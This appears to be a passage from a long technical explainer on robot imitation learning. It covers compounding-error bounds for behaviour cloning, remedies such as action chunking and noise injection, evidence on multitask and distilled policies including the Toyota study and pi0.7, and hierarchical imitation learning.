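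A simplified case shows why this is possible. Suppose there are a million candidate policies, one of them is the teacher's, and the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation. The learner discards every candidate that differs from the teacher in any of 1,000 demonstrations. A candidate that would depart from the teacher somewhere in 2% of demonstrations has about a two-in-a-billion chance of surviving. With a million candidates, the chance that any such policy survives is below 0.2%. The learner's policy will therefore almost certainly follow the teacher from start to finish in at least 98% of attempts, whether the task has 100 steps or 1,000.

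The quadratic bound still holds here, but $\epsilon$ falls as the task gets longer. If a policy makes one mistake in 2% of attempts, its error rate per step is 0.0002 when an attempt has 100 steps and 0.00002 when it has 1,000. A longer demonstration has more steps where a wrong policy's actions can differ from the teacher's, so the learner can rule that policy out sooner.

The logarithmic loss extends this idea to policies that output probabilities. Added up over a whole demonstration, it measures how likely the policy is to choose all the teacher's actions in turn. Experiments by Foster, Block and Misra gave a similar result: the shortfall did not grow with the horizon, and on Atari games it fell slightly.

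Rajaraman and colleagues get a different answer because they allow the teacher to follow a separate rule at each step. The teacher's action at step 40 then gives no information about step 41, so longer tasks require more learning. They also let the total penalty for errors grow with the number of steps. Real tasks probably lie between the two cases. A robot that folds a shirt uses the same network throughout, but a longer task usually contains some new movements to learn.

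### Why continuous actions are harder

All of these bounds depend on how often the learner's action differs from the teacher's. That makes sense when the learner chooses from a list, as a chess program does with legal moves or a language model does with tokens. But a robot joint can turn to any angle, so an output of 40.001 degrees counts as a mistake if the teacher chose 40.

Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner can estimate a simple curve to within about $1/n$ from $n$ exact samples and still get every new value slightly wrong. The error rate $\epsilon$ is then 1, so the quadratic bound is $T^2$, which is useless because the cost can never exceed $T$. Rounding the angles to a fixed list of values makes exact matches possible, but the rounding errors can also compound.

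They therefore measured the size of the errors instead, under conditions that look favourable. The system is *stable*, meaning the effect of any push fades exponentially, both when nobody reacts to it and when the teacher is in control. The teacher's policy is deterministic (it always gives the same action in the same situation) and smooth (its response does not change abruptly between similar situations).

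Even so, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that for some such systems, any smooth, deterministic policy can make far larger errors when it acts than the best achievable errors on the demonstrations. The ratio between the two grows at least in proportion to $1.05^T$, up to a ceiling, where $T$ is the number of steps. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. Adding the same amount of random noise to the policy's actions everywhere doesn't help. The result also covers inverse reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning from recordings, as long as the learner cannot practise.

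The proof uses two systems that produce the same recordings, so the learner cannot tell them apart. Each system's state has two coordinates, and the teacher's demonstrations near the resting point vary only in the first. Along that coordinate, the two teachers take the same actions and get the same results. Other demonstrations start in a separate region, where the right action follows a complicated curve. The learner can only estimate this curve, so its first action there causes a small deviation in the second coordinate.

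How the imitator should respond to a deviation depends on which system it is in. Suppose its response is $a$ times the deviation. With one choice of the numbers in the proof, each step multiplies the deviation by $1.4 + a$ in the first system and by $-0.9 + a$ in the second. The deviation shrinks only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1.

| Response $a$ | Multiplier in the first system | Multiplier in the second system |
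|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| −0.25 | 1.15 | −1.15 |
| −0.5 | 0.9 | −1.4 |

No value of $a$ works for both. Even with the best compromise, −0.25, the deviation is about 1,000 times as large after 50 steps.

Doing nothing would be safe, since both systems are stable by themselves. In the first system, the interaction between the two coordinates corrects deviations, but copying the teacher along the recorded coordinate cancels this interaction. A smooth policy that copies the teacher there cannot behave very differently a tiny distance away. A learner that knew which system it was in could choose a suitable $a$, so the difficulty comes from not knowing how the system responds.

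The problem is worse when a system is unstable without the teacher, like a broom balanced on a hand. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that for some of these systems, errors grow at least in proportion to $2^T$, up to a ceiling, for every method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations, even if it uses a more complicated policy.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated the difficult stable system. As training went on, the cloned policy's loss on held-out data fell while its errors in rollouts grew. Park and Levine saw the opposite mismatch, so neither a fall nor a rise in this loss reliably shows how well a policy will perform. In the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, purely random actions did better than every learned policy tested. The effects of random pushes fade in a stable system, but a policy that keeps reacting wrongly to its own errors makes those errors grow.

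### What the bounds imply for the number of demonstrations

The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about actions, errors and policies. The last column of the table shows roughly how much more data is needed to keep the total extra cost the same when a task grows from 100 to 200 steps, assuming that the error on the training situations is inversely proportional to the amount of data.

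| Result | Actions | Main conditions | Growth with horizon | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Match or mismatch | Fixed error rate on the teacher's situations | $T^2$ at most | 4 times |
| DAgger | Match or mismatch | Teacher can correct mistakes quickly | $T$ at most | 2 times |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | Match or mismatch | Separate rule for each step | $T^2$ in the worst case | 4 times |
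| Foster, Block and Misra | Exact match possible | One rule throughout, limited total cost | None | No more |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous | Smooth, deterministic policy and unknown system | At least $1.05^T$ in the worst case, up to a ceiling | About 130 times |

Foster, Block and Misra's guarantee is consistent with the exponential growth that Simchowitz and colleagues found, because the guarantee requires the learner to match the teacher's actions exactly, or at least give them a high probability. A learner can do this when it chooses from a list of tokens, but not when it has to produce exact joint angles.

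None of these results gives the number of demonstrations that a particular robot needs. A worst-case lower bound shows that at least one very difficult task exists, but the robot's actual task may be very different. By Rajaraman and colleagues' formula, a learner would need about 10 million demonstrations, ignoring constants, to lose no more than one step's worth of reward on a task with 1,000 possible situations and 100 steps. ALOHA's cameras can produce far more than 1,000 different images and its tasks last hundreds of steps, yet it learned from 50 demonstrations per task. Its network can treat similar images alike, whereas the formula covers the case where every situation requires an unrelated action.

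The exponential result would be even less accurate if applied to every robot. At $1.05^T$, the data needed would double about every 14 steps, or every 0.3 seconds of ALOHA's movement. ALOHA's results show no such pattern, although the theorem does not cover ALOHA's policy, because the policy executes several actions at a time.

Upper bounds can be uninformative too. With an error rate of 1% and 1,000 steps, $T^2\epsilon$ is 10,000, ten times the highest possible cost. The strictest version of DAgger's guarantee requires a number of rounds that grows with $(uT)^2$, but 15 rounds were enough for the kart. The theory is more useful for deciding what kind of data to collect. More flawless demonstrations may help little if a mistake is hard to undo or the recordings contain no recoveries.

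### How to stop errors from growing

Simchowitz and colleagues' proof does not apply if the policy or the data break one of its conditions, and several common practices in robotics break at least one.

With action chunking, a policy carries out several predicted actions before it takes a new observation. The policy gets less feedback, but in a stable system the effects of earlier errors have time to fade. Suppose that each time the policy reacts to a deviation, the deviation triples and then shrinks by 10% per step. If the policy reacts at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 2.7 each time. If it reacts only every 20 steps, the deviation falls to about 36% of its previous size from one reaction to the next. The deviation shrinks overall if the policy waits more than ten steps between reactions.

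Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved a general version of this. If the system is stable on its own and the chunks are long enough, the error in an attempt is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the attempt lasts. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the numbers that describe the system and the policy, so short chunks can be enough. The proof also requires the learned policy to be stable in an imagined version of the system, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

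The robot has to carry out each chunk of predicted actions without using new observations. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of this in a simulation where a robot assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it. Policies that predicted many actions but executed only one before predicting again did much worse than those that executed somewhat longer chunks. The policies had full information about the scene's state and copied a deterministic teacher, so missing information and inconsistent demonstrations cannot explain the whole benefit of executing longer chunks.

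Chunking worked on this task because the policy gave target positions to a fast low-level controller, which corrected small disturbances and made the system stable. ALOHA's policy also outputs target positions, so it may benefit in the same way. Chunking failed badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that lacks this stability. Long chunks also leave a robot unable to react to unexpected events partway through.

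Engineers often choose diffusion policies, which turn random numbers into movements, because people do the same task in different ways. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that these policies may also help when the teacher always does the same thing. In a system where one of two opposite corrections removes a deviation completely and the other makes it larger, a policy that always picks the same correction may always be wrong. A policy that picks at random has an even chance of removing the deviation at each step, and the deviation doesn't return once removed. After ten steps, the chance that it remains is about one in a thousand, though in that case it will have become very large.

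This trick requires randomness that depends on the situation, because the size of the correction has to match the deviation. A diffusion policy can produce such randomness. In the simulations of the difficult stable system, it did better than ordinary cloning, and adding chunking improved it further. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody has shown that diffusion policies on real robots succeed by using this trick.

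Ordinary cloning can also work well if the demonstrations vary enough. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the error grows only in proportion to the horizon when the teacher's situations spread smoothly in every direction and the teacher keeps the system stable. The two systems in their proof would then look different in the recordings, because some demonstrations would include deviations in the missing coordinate. A very consistent teacher may therefore provide worse data than one whose starting positions and movements vary, as long as the variation includes good recoveries.

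**Noise while the teacher acts.** A team can create this variation deliberately. The computer adds small random changes to the teacher's actions as the robot carries them out, but records the actions the teacher intended. The recordings then show how the teacher responds when the robot is slightly off course. Like Pomerleau's shifted images, they pair an off-course position with the right correction, but here the teacher supplies the correction.

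Zhang and colleagues proved that ordinary cloning on a mixture of half clean and half noisy demonstrations limits the growth of errors to a factor proportional to the horizon, even in systems that are unstable without the teacher. The teacher must be able to recover when the noise pushes the system off course, and both the system and the policies must be smooth. A team can collect all the demonstrations at once, without first running the learner's policy and asking the teacher to label what it did. The noise is efficient because it pushes the system furthest in the directions where mistakes have the largest effect, so the recordings contain the clearest corrections where the policy most needs them.

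The results depend on how the noise is used. On HalfCheetah, policies trained on the noisy actions failed badly, while those trained on the teacher's intended actions improved. Using only noisy demonstrations can leave an error that more data cannot remove, because the noise shifts the average path away from the one the teacher would normally follow. With enough noise and a suitable mix of noisy and noise-free demonstrations, the simple method performed about as well on HalfCheetah as DAgger and DART, an earlier method that repeatedly adjusts the noise to resemble the learner's own errors.

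The teachers in these simulations were trained policies, which respond to a push in the same way every time. A person trying to insert a battery while the robot's arms jitter might respond less consistently, and a push at the wrong moment could damage the parts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that equal noise in every direction may be unsuitable for highly dexterous work. Their assumption of smoothness is also harder to justify during contact, because the forces on a battery change abruptly when it touches the edge of the slot.

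## Does training one policy on many tasks help or hurt?

The remedies for compounding error work within a single task. A team whose robot must do many tasks can also train one policy on all the demonstrations together, hoping that each new task will then need fewer demonstrations of its own. Training on other tasks can improve a policy's performance on a given task (*transfer*) or harm it (*interference*), and both often happen at once.

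### How tasks help and hinder one another

Transfer happens because almost every useful task requires a network to pick out objects in camera images, judge where the gripper is and move it smoothly. If the network has already learned these skills from other tasks, 50 demonstrations of a new task only have to teach what is new. The other tasks also add objects, backgrounds and lighting that the new demonstrations lack, so the policy may cope better with unfamiliar scenes.

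One cause of interference is *conflicting gradients*. Each training step changes the network's numbers in the direction that most reduces the loss on a few examples. Suppose one number affects how firmly the gripper closes. Training on examples of lifting a full bottle raises that number, and training on examples of picking up an egg lowers it. The steps partly cancel, and training may settle on a grip that suits neither object.

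The network can avoid this by learning to treat bottles and eggs differently, but that uses some of its *capacity*, which is how much a network of its size can represent. If a team adds tasks without enlarging the network, less capacity remains for each task.

Tasks that look alike cause a different problem. If a kiwi and a banana are both on the table, the camera images don't show which one the user wants moved. Suppose half the demonstrations move the gripper 10 cm left to the kiwi and half move it 10 cm right to the banana. A policy trained on squared error that ignores the instruction does best by staying in the middle, which gives an average loss of 100, compared with 200 for always going left. A policy that outputs probabilities will pick a side at random and do the wrong task half the time.

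### The Toyota study

In the most careful test of shared training so far, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute trained a diffusion policy on about 1,700 hours of recordings (*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, 2025).

| Source of recordings | Hours | Tasks | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute's own robots | 468 | 362 | 46,063 |
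| People with hand-held grippers | 32 | 129 | 10,851 |
| Simulation | 45 | 41 | 7,348 |
| Public robot datasets | about 1,150 | | |

They then compared three policies on each task: one trained from scratch on only that task's demonstrations, the shared policy as it came out of pretraining, and a copy of the shared policy fine-tuned on the task's demonstrations. All three used the same type of network, so any difference had to come from the data and the training.

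The testing was unusually strict. On real robots, each policy had 50 rollouts per task and condition, in random order, and the tester did not know which policy was in control. The tester matched the objects on the table to a reference picture laid over the camera view, so that every policy began with the same arrangement. Other staff later re-scored about a quarter of the rollouts and disagreed about success in 2.3% of cases. The results cover 1,800 rollouts on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation.

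These numbers are large for robotics, but even with 50 rollouts, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. Barreiros and colleagues warn that many robotics papers, which use fewer rollouts, may be reporting statistical noise.

On tasks already in the pretraining data, the fine-tuned policies did better overall than the single-task policies, both in simulation and on real robots. Shared training helped most when the test differed from the demonstrations. In normal conditions the advantage was small, with the fine-tuned policy clearly better on three of 16 simulated tasks and clearly worse on one. With different lighting, textures and camera positions, it was clearly better on ten and worse on one.

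The team also taught real robots five long tasks that were not in the pretraining data, such as coring and slicing an apple and fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle wheel. Compared with single-task policies, the fine-tuned policies succeeded clearly more often on two of the five and completed more of the steps on four. The fine-tuned policy sometimes finished setting out a breakfast tray with nine items, which the single-task policy never did.

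Fine-tuned policies also needed fewer demonstrations, matching the single-task ones across five new simulated tasks with less than 30% of the data. On the breakfast tray task, a policy fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations, about 34 of 229, completed more of the task than a single-task policy trained on all of them. Full successes on these tasks were rare, so the comparisons rely mainly on the share of steps completed. The reduction in data is therefore measured against rather weak policies and may be different for reliable ones.

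Pretraining on more tasks gave better results. The team repeated the simulated experiment after pretraining on a quarter of the institute's tasks, half of them, all of them, and all of them plus the public data. Each increase clearly improved the results when a new task had only 15% of its demonstrations. The extra pretraining made less difference when the new task had plenty of demonstrations of its own.

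**Without fine-tuning**, the shared policy did no better overall than policies trained from scratch. In simulation, they performed about equally. On real robots, the shared policy did worse in normal conditions and on robot stations that had not supplied demonstrations of the task, and about the same with unfamiliar objects. The table shows success rates for two tasks on real robots in normal conditions.

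| Task | Demonstrations | Single-task | Shared | Shared, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a kiwi in the centre of the table | 49 | 44% | 20% | 82% |
| Turn a mug the right way up | 490 | 84% | 56% | 88% |

With 49 demonstrations, pretraining and fine-tuning nearly doubled the success rate. With 490, they added two successes in 50 attempts, which could be due to chance. Cowling's tests showed the same pattern.

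The shared policy often failed because it did the wrong task. When told to move the kiwi, it would pick up something else on the table. Barreiros and colleagues partly blame the small network that processed the written instructions, and mention early signs that models with better language processing have less trouble.

They also found an unexpected benefit in demonstrations that began with a pause. Policies trained on these demonstrations were slow to start moving in simulation, as Cowling found. Cutting the pauses from the pretraining data removed the delay, but the shared policy then did the wrong task more often. Their explanation is that nothing in the scene has moved yet during a pause, so only the instruction distinguishes one task from another. Training on these moments may have taught the network to use the instruction.

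After finishing the tests, the team found a mistake in its code. Recordings from different robots cover different ranges of movement, so the software rescales the values from each source to a common range before training. During pretraining, it had rescaled some examples with the settings for the wrong source. Repeating all the tests on real robots would have cost too much, so the team trained a corrected shared policy and tested it on the 16 familiar tasks in simulation. The correction made little difference in normal conditions, but with changed lighting and textures, the corrected policy was better overall and on four individual tasks.

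The error therefore probably made shared training look slightly worse than it is, although nobody has checked this on real robots. A limitation that may matter more is that the reported uncertainty covers only the rollouts, even though two training runs on the same data can produce policies of different quality.

### When joint training falls behind

*Distillation for Efficient Multitask Manipulation Policies via Conditional Flow Matching* (Deshmukh, Mahdi and colleagues, 2026) studied much smaller sets of tasks in simulation. A program generated 100 demonstrations of each task. The researchers trained a separate policy, which they call an expert, for each task, and one policy of the same size on all the demonstrations. They ran 100 rollouts per task for each policy. The last column of the table shows the result of their remedy.

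| Task | Separate experts | One policy, plain training | One policy, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplug charger | 70% | 85% | 79% |
| Put books on shelf | 58% | 69% | 74% |
| Open oven | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| Take frame off hanger | 35% | 36% | 77% |
| Open box | 99% | 97% | 83% |
| Open fridge | 46% | 31% | 77% |
| Take shoes out of box | 72% | 54% | 83% |
| Close door | 67% | 45% | 84% |
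| Average | 64.4% | 61.4% | 79.5% |

Plain joint training improved results on the charger and book tasks but made them much worse on the door, shoe and fridge tasks. The three-point difference between the averages is small enough to be due to chance. But the joint policy also did worse than the experts when trained on 2, 4 and 16 tasks, and a larger network did not close the gap at 16 tasks.

The remedy is a form of *distillation*, which means training one network to imitate the outputs of others. The policies in this study use flow matching, which, like diffusion, turns random numbers $z_0$ into a movement step by step. At each point on the way the network outputs a velocity, the direction and speed at which the numbers should change. Ordinary training takes a demonstrated movement $z_1$ and teaches the network to follow the straight line between the two, whose velocity is:

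$$v = z_1 - z_0$$

Lines to many different movements pass close to the same point, so the correct answer there changes from one example to the next. The changes are larger when the examples come from eight tasks than when they come from one. In a small illustration, Deshmukh and colleagues trained networks to turn random numbers into values close to −5 for one task and close to 5 for another. Two networks trained separately each produced values close to their target, but a single network trained on both tasks produced more scattered values.

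An expert that has finished training gives one settled velocity at each point. The shared policy can copy this velocity, but it would then copy the expert's mistakes as well, so it also keeps learning from the demonstrations. With $L_{\text{demo}}$ as the loss on the demonstrations and $L_{\text{expert}}$ as the loss on the expert's velocities, training minimises:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{demo}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{expert}}$$

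With equal weights ($\lambda = 0.5$), the shared policy succeeded in 79.5% of attempts, 15 points more than the experts it learned from. The largest gains came on tasks where the experts were weak. For example, learning to open boxes and ovens may have helped the policy open the fridge. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, average success was only 69% and 68%. Such a sharp peak is hard to explain, and may be partly due to luck in training. An older method that aligns the networks' internal features also beat the experts, averaging 73.5%, which makes it more likely that the benefit of sharing is real.

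With 16 tasks, the distilled policy fell back to about the experts' average. A larger network restored its advantage, so the original network was probably too small.

This method achieves a higher success rate with the same 100 demonstrations per task, but it still requires training an expert for every task first. Deshmukh and colleagues did not test whether distillation would let a team collect fewer demonstrations.

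The two studies agree more than their main results suggest. In both, a policy trained on all the tasks matched or did worse than policies trained on one task each. Shared training helped only with a further step that focused on a single task. Barreiros and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy for each task, while Deshmukh and colleagues used an expert as a guide. The causes of the interference probably differed. In Barreiros and colleagues' study, several tasks started from the same scene and the policy often chose the wrong one. Deshmukh and colleagues' simulated tasks involve different objects, and the policy could do them without any instruction, so conflicting gradients and limited capacity are likelier explanations there.

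### One large model with better labels

A bigger network with better language processing might not need this extra step. The American company Physical Intelligence released $\pi_{0.7}$ in April 2026. It has about 5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and is built on a model already trained on images and text. Its training data includes demonstrations from many kinds of robot, attempts by earlier policies, videos of people and material from the web.

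Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) compared $\pi_{0.7}$, a single policy for many tasks, with the company's specialist policies, each trained for one task. The specialists for folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes had improved through reinforcement learning. Without fine-tuning, $\pi_{0.7}$ succeeded about as often as these specialists and completed more boxes and more of the difficult laundry per hour. It also roughly matched specialists on other jobs, such as peeling vegetables and replacing a bin bag.

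This is partly because $\pi_{0.7}$ had learned from the specialists. Its training data included recordings of their attempts, and a version trained without any attempts by earlier policies did worse on all the espresso, box and laundry tasks. As in the distillation study, the company had to train specialists before it could merge them. One policy now does all these jobs, but the result doesn't show that training a single policy from the start would have cost less.

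**Using weak demonstrations.** Recordings of failures and clumsy attempts would normally make a cloned policy worse. Ai and colleagues label each recording with how long the attempt took, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake at each point. The policy learns to predict the action from both the observation and the labels, so it can learn what a poor attempt looks like without treating it as the normal way to do the task. When the robot is working, the engineers set the labels to quality 5, no mistakes, and a duration near the fast end of the recordings.

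They tested this on folding T-shirts and shorts, training on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the demonstrations and then on all of them. With labels, performance kept improving as they added worse demonstrations, whereas without labels the extra data could make the policy worse. In the cost formula, labelling raises $u$, the share of usable recordings. People have to score the recordings for quality and mark the mistakes, but they don't have to record the task again.

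$\pi_{0.7}$ folded shirts on a pair of UR5e industrial arms in 80% of attempts, although the company had collected no folding demonstrations on that robot. Most of the folding demonstrations came from a small pair of arms, much lighter than the UR5e. A second model guided $\pi_{0.7}$ by generating pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later.

Ten of the company's most experienced operators also tried to fold a shirt by steering the same robot. They averaged 375 hours of teleoperation experience, but had never folded shirts on this robot and had no time to practise. Like the policy, they succeeded about 80% of the time, and on average they completed slightly more of the task (91%, against 86% for the policy). The comparison is rough because each operator had only three attempts, and they would presumably have improved with practice. Still, the company got a usable policy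 for this robot without recording anyone folding a shirt on it.

### Teaching with instructions instead of demonstrations

Ai and colleagues also tried to teach $\pi_{0.7}$ new tasks by talking it through them. In the best-known test, a robot had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task the team had never collected demonstrations for. According to Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, *π0.7* (2026), when the robot was given a single instruction to load the sweet potato, it made a few false starts and then completed only part of the task.

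A person then coached the robot through the task with instructions such as "open the air fryer", and it did much better. After several coached attempts, the team used the recorded instructions to train a second policy that generates the next instruction based on the scene. On five tasks, the robot performed about as well with this policy as with a human coach, and nobody had to teleoperate it.

The wording of the instructions can matter a lot. The newsletter SavvyMonk reports that success in the air-fryer test rose from about 5% to 95% after researchers spent half an hour improving their explanation. The figure is second-hand, and it compares a poor explanation with a good one, so it doesn't measure the effect of coaching. If it is right, users would have to learn to explain tasks well, but half an hour is much less than the 6.7 hours that 200 demonstrations take in the earlier illustration.

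Coaching works only if the robot can already carry out each step. It could not teach a grip or a twist of the wrist that the policy had never learned.

### Did the robot recombine skills or remember them?

If $\pi_{0.7}$ can combine skills from unrelated tasks, users may be able to coach it through a wide variety of jobs. But if it succeeded because its training data already contained something very similar, coaching will work only for tasks close to those already demonstrated.

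Physical Intelligence searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some material from DROID, a public dataset recorded on a different robot. The company considers these recordings quite different from the test and concludes that the model combined what it learned from several sources.

The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes this. In the DROID clip that the company published, a robot arm opens the drawer of an air fryer and puts a bottle inside. The sweet potato task involves mostly the same steps with a different object. The article compares this overlap to data contamination in language models, where a model does well on a test because the questions were in its training text.

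Some other experiments by Ai and colleagues support recombination. In the training data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. $\pi_{0.7}$ followed instructions to do the opposite much more reliably than the company's earlier models. A policy relying on memory of similar recordings would have tended towards the usual arrangement. But this test only swaps the destinations of two familiar movements, which is easier than operating a new appliance.

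Ai and colleagues also trained their model without the fifth of their robot data that had the most varied tasks. It did much worse on short, unfamiliar tasks than a model trained without a random fifth. This result fits both explanations, since varied data may teach a model to recombine skills or may just be more likely to contain something close to the test. A more direct experiment would be to train the model without any recordings of air fryers or similar appliances and then repeat the sweet-potato test.

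Ai and colleagues accept that they cannot say for certain which tasks are new to the model, because so much of the data might be related. They argue that the distinction matters little in practice, since in either case a user can ask for a task without collecting data for it. That is true of tasks that work, but Lucy Shi, a researcher at the company, is quoted on BusinessGhana as saying that it is also hard to predict "where it will succeed or fail". For someone planning to teach a robot a thousand tasks, it matters which ones will need demonstrations, and at the moment the only way to find out is to try them.

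### What each added task costs

In the earlier illustration, pretraining cut the demonstrations for each task to 30%, or 2 hours. At 15%, the figure from the breakfast tray, a task would need 1 hour, and pretraining would break even after 300 tasks instead of 364. The total time still rises with every task, but much more slowly. A task that works from instructions alone needs no demonstrations, only time for coaching and testing.

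Commercial practice suggests that most new tasks are not yet in that last group. In October 2026, six months after $\pi_{0.7}$, Physical Intelligence launched a test version of a service that lets other firms upload their own data and fine-tune its latest models on it. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) promises that these models substantially reduce the data needed for a new task, but does not suggest that customers will need none.

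Reliability is one reason to keep collecting data. Ai and colleagues report that $\pi_{0.7}$ often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, but 60 to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. A robot that drops one plate in four would be of little use in a restaurant. Given the power law that Lin and colleagues found, raising success on new tasks to the level of trained ones may take many more demonstrations.

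Interference also adds testing time that the formula leaves out. Retraining a single shared policy to add a task may worsen performance on any old task, as happened with closing the door in the distillation study, whereas this cannot happen when each task has its own fine-tuned copy. A careful team would therefore retest every task after retraining a shared policy. With 40 attempts per task at Cowling's pace, one round of tests on 100 tasks would take about 56 hours. If the team added the tasks in ten batches of ten and retested the whole collection after every batch, testing would take about 310 hours, more than the 200 hours needed to record the demonstrations.

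## Why are long tasks with several stages harder to copy?

Clearing a table or cooking a meal takes many stages, and failing at one of them can spoil the whole job. Suppose a task has $n$ stages, the robot succeeds at each with probability $p$, and the result of one stage doesn't affect the others. The chance of completing the task is then $p^n$. With ten stages at 95% each, the chance is about 60%. To complete the same task 90% of the time, the robot needs to succeed at each stage about 99% of the time.

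| Stages | Task success at 95% per stage | Task success at 99% per stage | Needed per stage for 90% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 97.9% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 99.5% |

Long tasks therefore take more work to teach. Each demonstration takes longer, and the robot needs more of them because every stage has to be more reliable. If success improved with data only as fast as the scores did in Lin and colleagues' mouse-placing task, cutting failures from 5% to 1% per stage would take about 20 times as much data.

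### When one stage affects the next

Stages are rarely independent. A robot might pick up a jug in a way that works for carrying but makes pouring impossible. Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in simulated household tasks in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*. They started the same trained skills either from clean starting points or from wherever the previous skill had left the robot. When chained together, the skills almost never completed a whole task, partly because a skill could reach its own goal but leave the robot, the objects or the camera views in a state from which the next skill couldn't start.

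Long tasks with several stages are harder to copy because distribution shift occurs between stages, as it does between single actions (where the worst-case loss grows with $T^2\epsilon$). Teachers usually finish each stage neatly, so their recordings contain few examples of starting the next stage from an awkward position.

Retries make a robot more likely to finish a long task. If it can try each failed stage once more with the same 95% chance of success, its success rate per stage rises to 99.75%, and it completes all ten stages 97.5% of the time instead of 60%. But it has to notice the failure, and the object must still be within reach. The completion rate is also higher if failures cluster. If the robot failed at every stage in the same 5% of room layouts and succeeded in the rest, it would complete the task 95% of the time, even without retries.

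### What a plain recording leaves out

A recording of observations and actions doesn't include the teacher's current subgoal, when one stage ends, or why the teacher does things in a particular order.

A robot that doesn't know its current subgoal may not be able to tell which action is right. A closed fridge looks the same before and after the robot puts the food away, so one image doesn't show whether to open the door or leave. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives its policy both images from the previous two seconds and an estimate of how far the task has progressed. The robot completed 26.9% of tasks when a trained network made this estimate, compared with 25.2% when the estimate came from a clock.

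Demonstrations that don't mark when the task is complete can also lead to errors in a policy. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, found that in many demonstrations the operator kept moving after completing the task. Their 2025 policy had trained on this extra movement too, and it often stopped before reaching the goal. They cut the extra movement from the 2026 training data.

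The 2025 system also divided each demonstration into equal slices of time, as a rough substitute for stages. When Larchenko and colleagues compared the slices with annotations of the actual steps, the slice boundaries were no closer to the real ones than random boundaries would have been. They replaced the slices with stages based on the annotations, so someone had to label the recordings as well as make them.

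The reason for the order of steps matters when something goes wrong. A person opens the fridge before picking up the food because they won't have a free hand afterwards. A policy that skips this step ends up in front of a closed fridge with both hands full, and may be unable to continue because no demonstration shows what to do from there.

### How many orders does a teacher have to show?

Suppose a robot has to put ten toys in a box. There are $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ possible orders. The demonstrations don't need to cover every order, because only which toys are still on the floor matters, but there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations of those. In 252 of them, exactly five toys are in the box. If 200 demonstrations each followed a random order, about 45% of these 252 combinations would not appear in any demonstration.

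The teacher could always use the same order, which would reduce the number of scenes to 11. But if the robot then missed a toy and carried on, it would face a scene it had never seen in training. Neural networks can handle some of these unfamiliar scenes by treating similar toys alike. Another solution is to separately teach the robot how to put away a toy and how to choose the next one.

### Splitting the policy into two levels

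In *hierarchical imitation learning*, a high-level policy picks the next subgoal, and a low-level policy carries out the movements until that subgoal is complete. *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of leaving a building. The high-level policy chooses "go to the elevator", then "take the elevator down", then "walk out", while the low-level policies walk and press buttons.

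In the simplest version, the teacher marks the subgoals in each demonstration. The computer trains each low-level policy on the segments for its subgoal, and the high-level policy on the sequence of subgoals. A task with ten stages then involves only ten high-level decisions, even if it takes thousands of movements.

Le and colleagues also combined this with DAgger, so that the teacher corrects the learner's own attempts:

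1. The learner attempts the task, and the teacher checks only whether it succeeded.
2. If it failed, the teacher names the right subgoal at each point where the learner chose one.
3. The teacher then checks the subtasks in order, for as long as the learner had chosen the right subgoals.
4. At the first subtask that failed, the teacher gives the correct action for every step.

Suppose a task has $H$ stages of $L$ actions each. With ordinary DAgger, the teacher labels all $HL$ actions of a failed attempt. Here the teacher names $H$ subgoals, makes at most $H$ checks and labels $L$ actions. If each label or check takes the same effort, the ratio is:

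$$\frac{2H + L}{HL}$$

A task with ten stages of 100 actions each then needs 120 labels and checks instead of 1,000. Le and colleagues proved, under simplified assumptions, that the upper limit on the teacher's total effort falls by at least this ratio, not counting the initial check of every attempt.

They tested the method on mazes of 16 rooms with lava to avoid, where the shortest route took at least 45 steps. The subgoals were to enter the next room to the north, south, east or west, or to go to the target. The two-level version of DAgger approached 100% success on new mazes within 1,000 attempts, with much less teaching effort than the ordinary version. It needed most of its action labels early on, because once the learner could cross a room, the teacher mainly had to correct its choice of rooms.

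However, the experiment counted labels and did not measure how long a person took to give them. Naming a subgoal may take more thought than giving one steering command, and the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) notes that asking people for high-level actions can add to their work. A maze also has obvious subgoals, whereas for a kitchen task someone has to decide where one stage ends and the next begins.

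If low-level demonstrations are too expensive, the robot can learn the movements by trial and error. Le and colleagues tried this on the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which takes more than 200 actions. The teacher gave only the order of four subgoals: reach the bottom of the stairs, fetch the key, return to the stairs and open the door. The learner mastered the first three quickly, but the door was harder and results varied widely between runs. The teacher didn't need to know how to play the game, but the researchers had to supply software that detected when each subgoal was complete.

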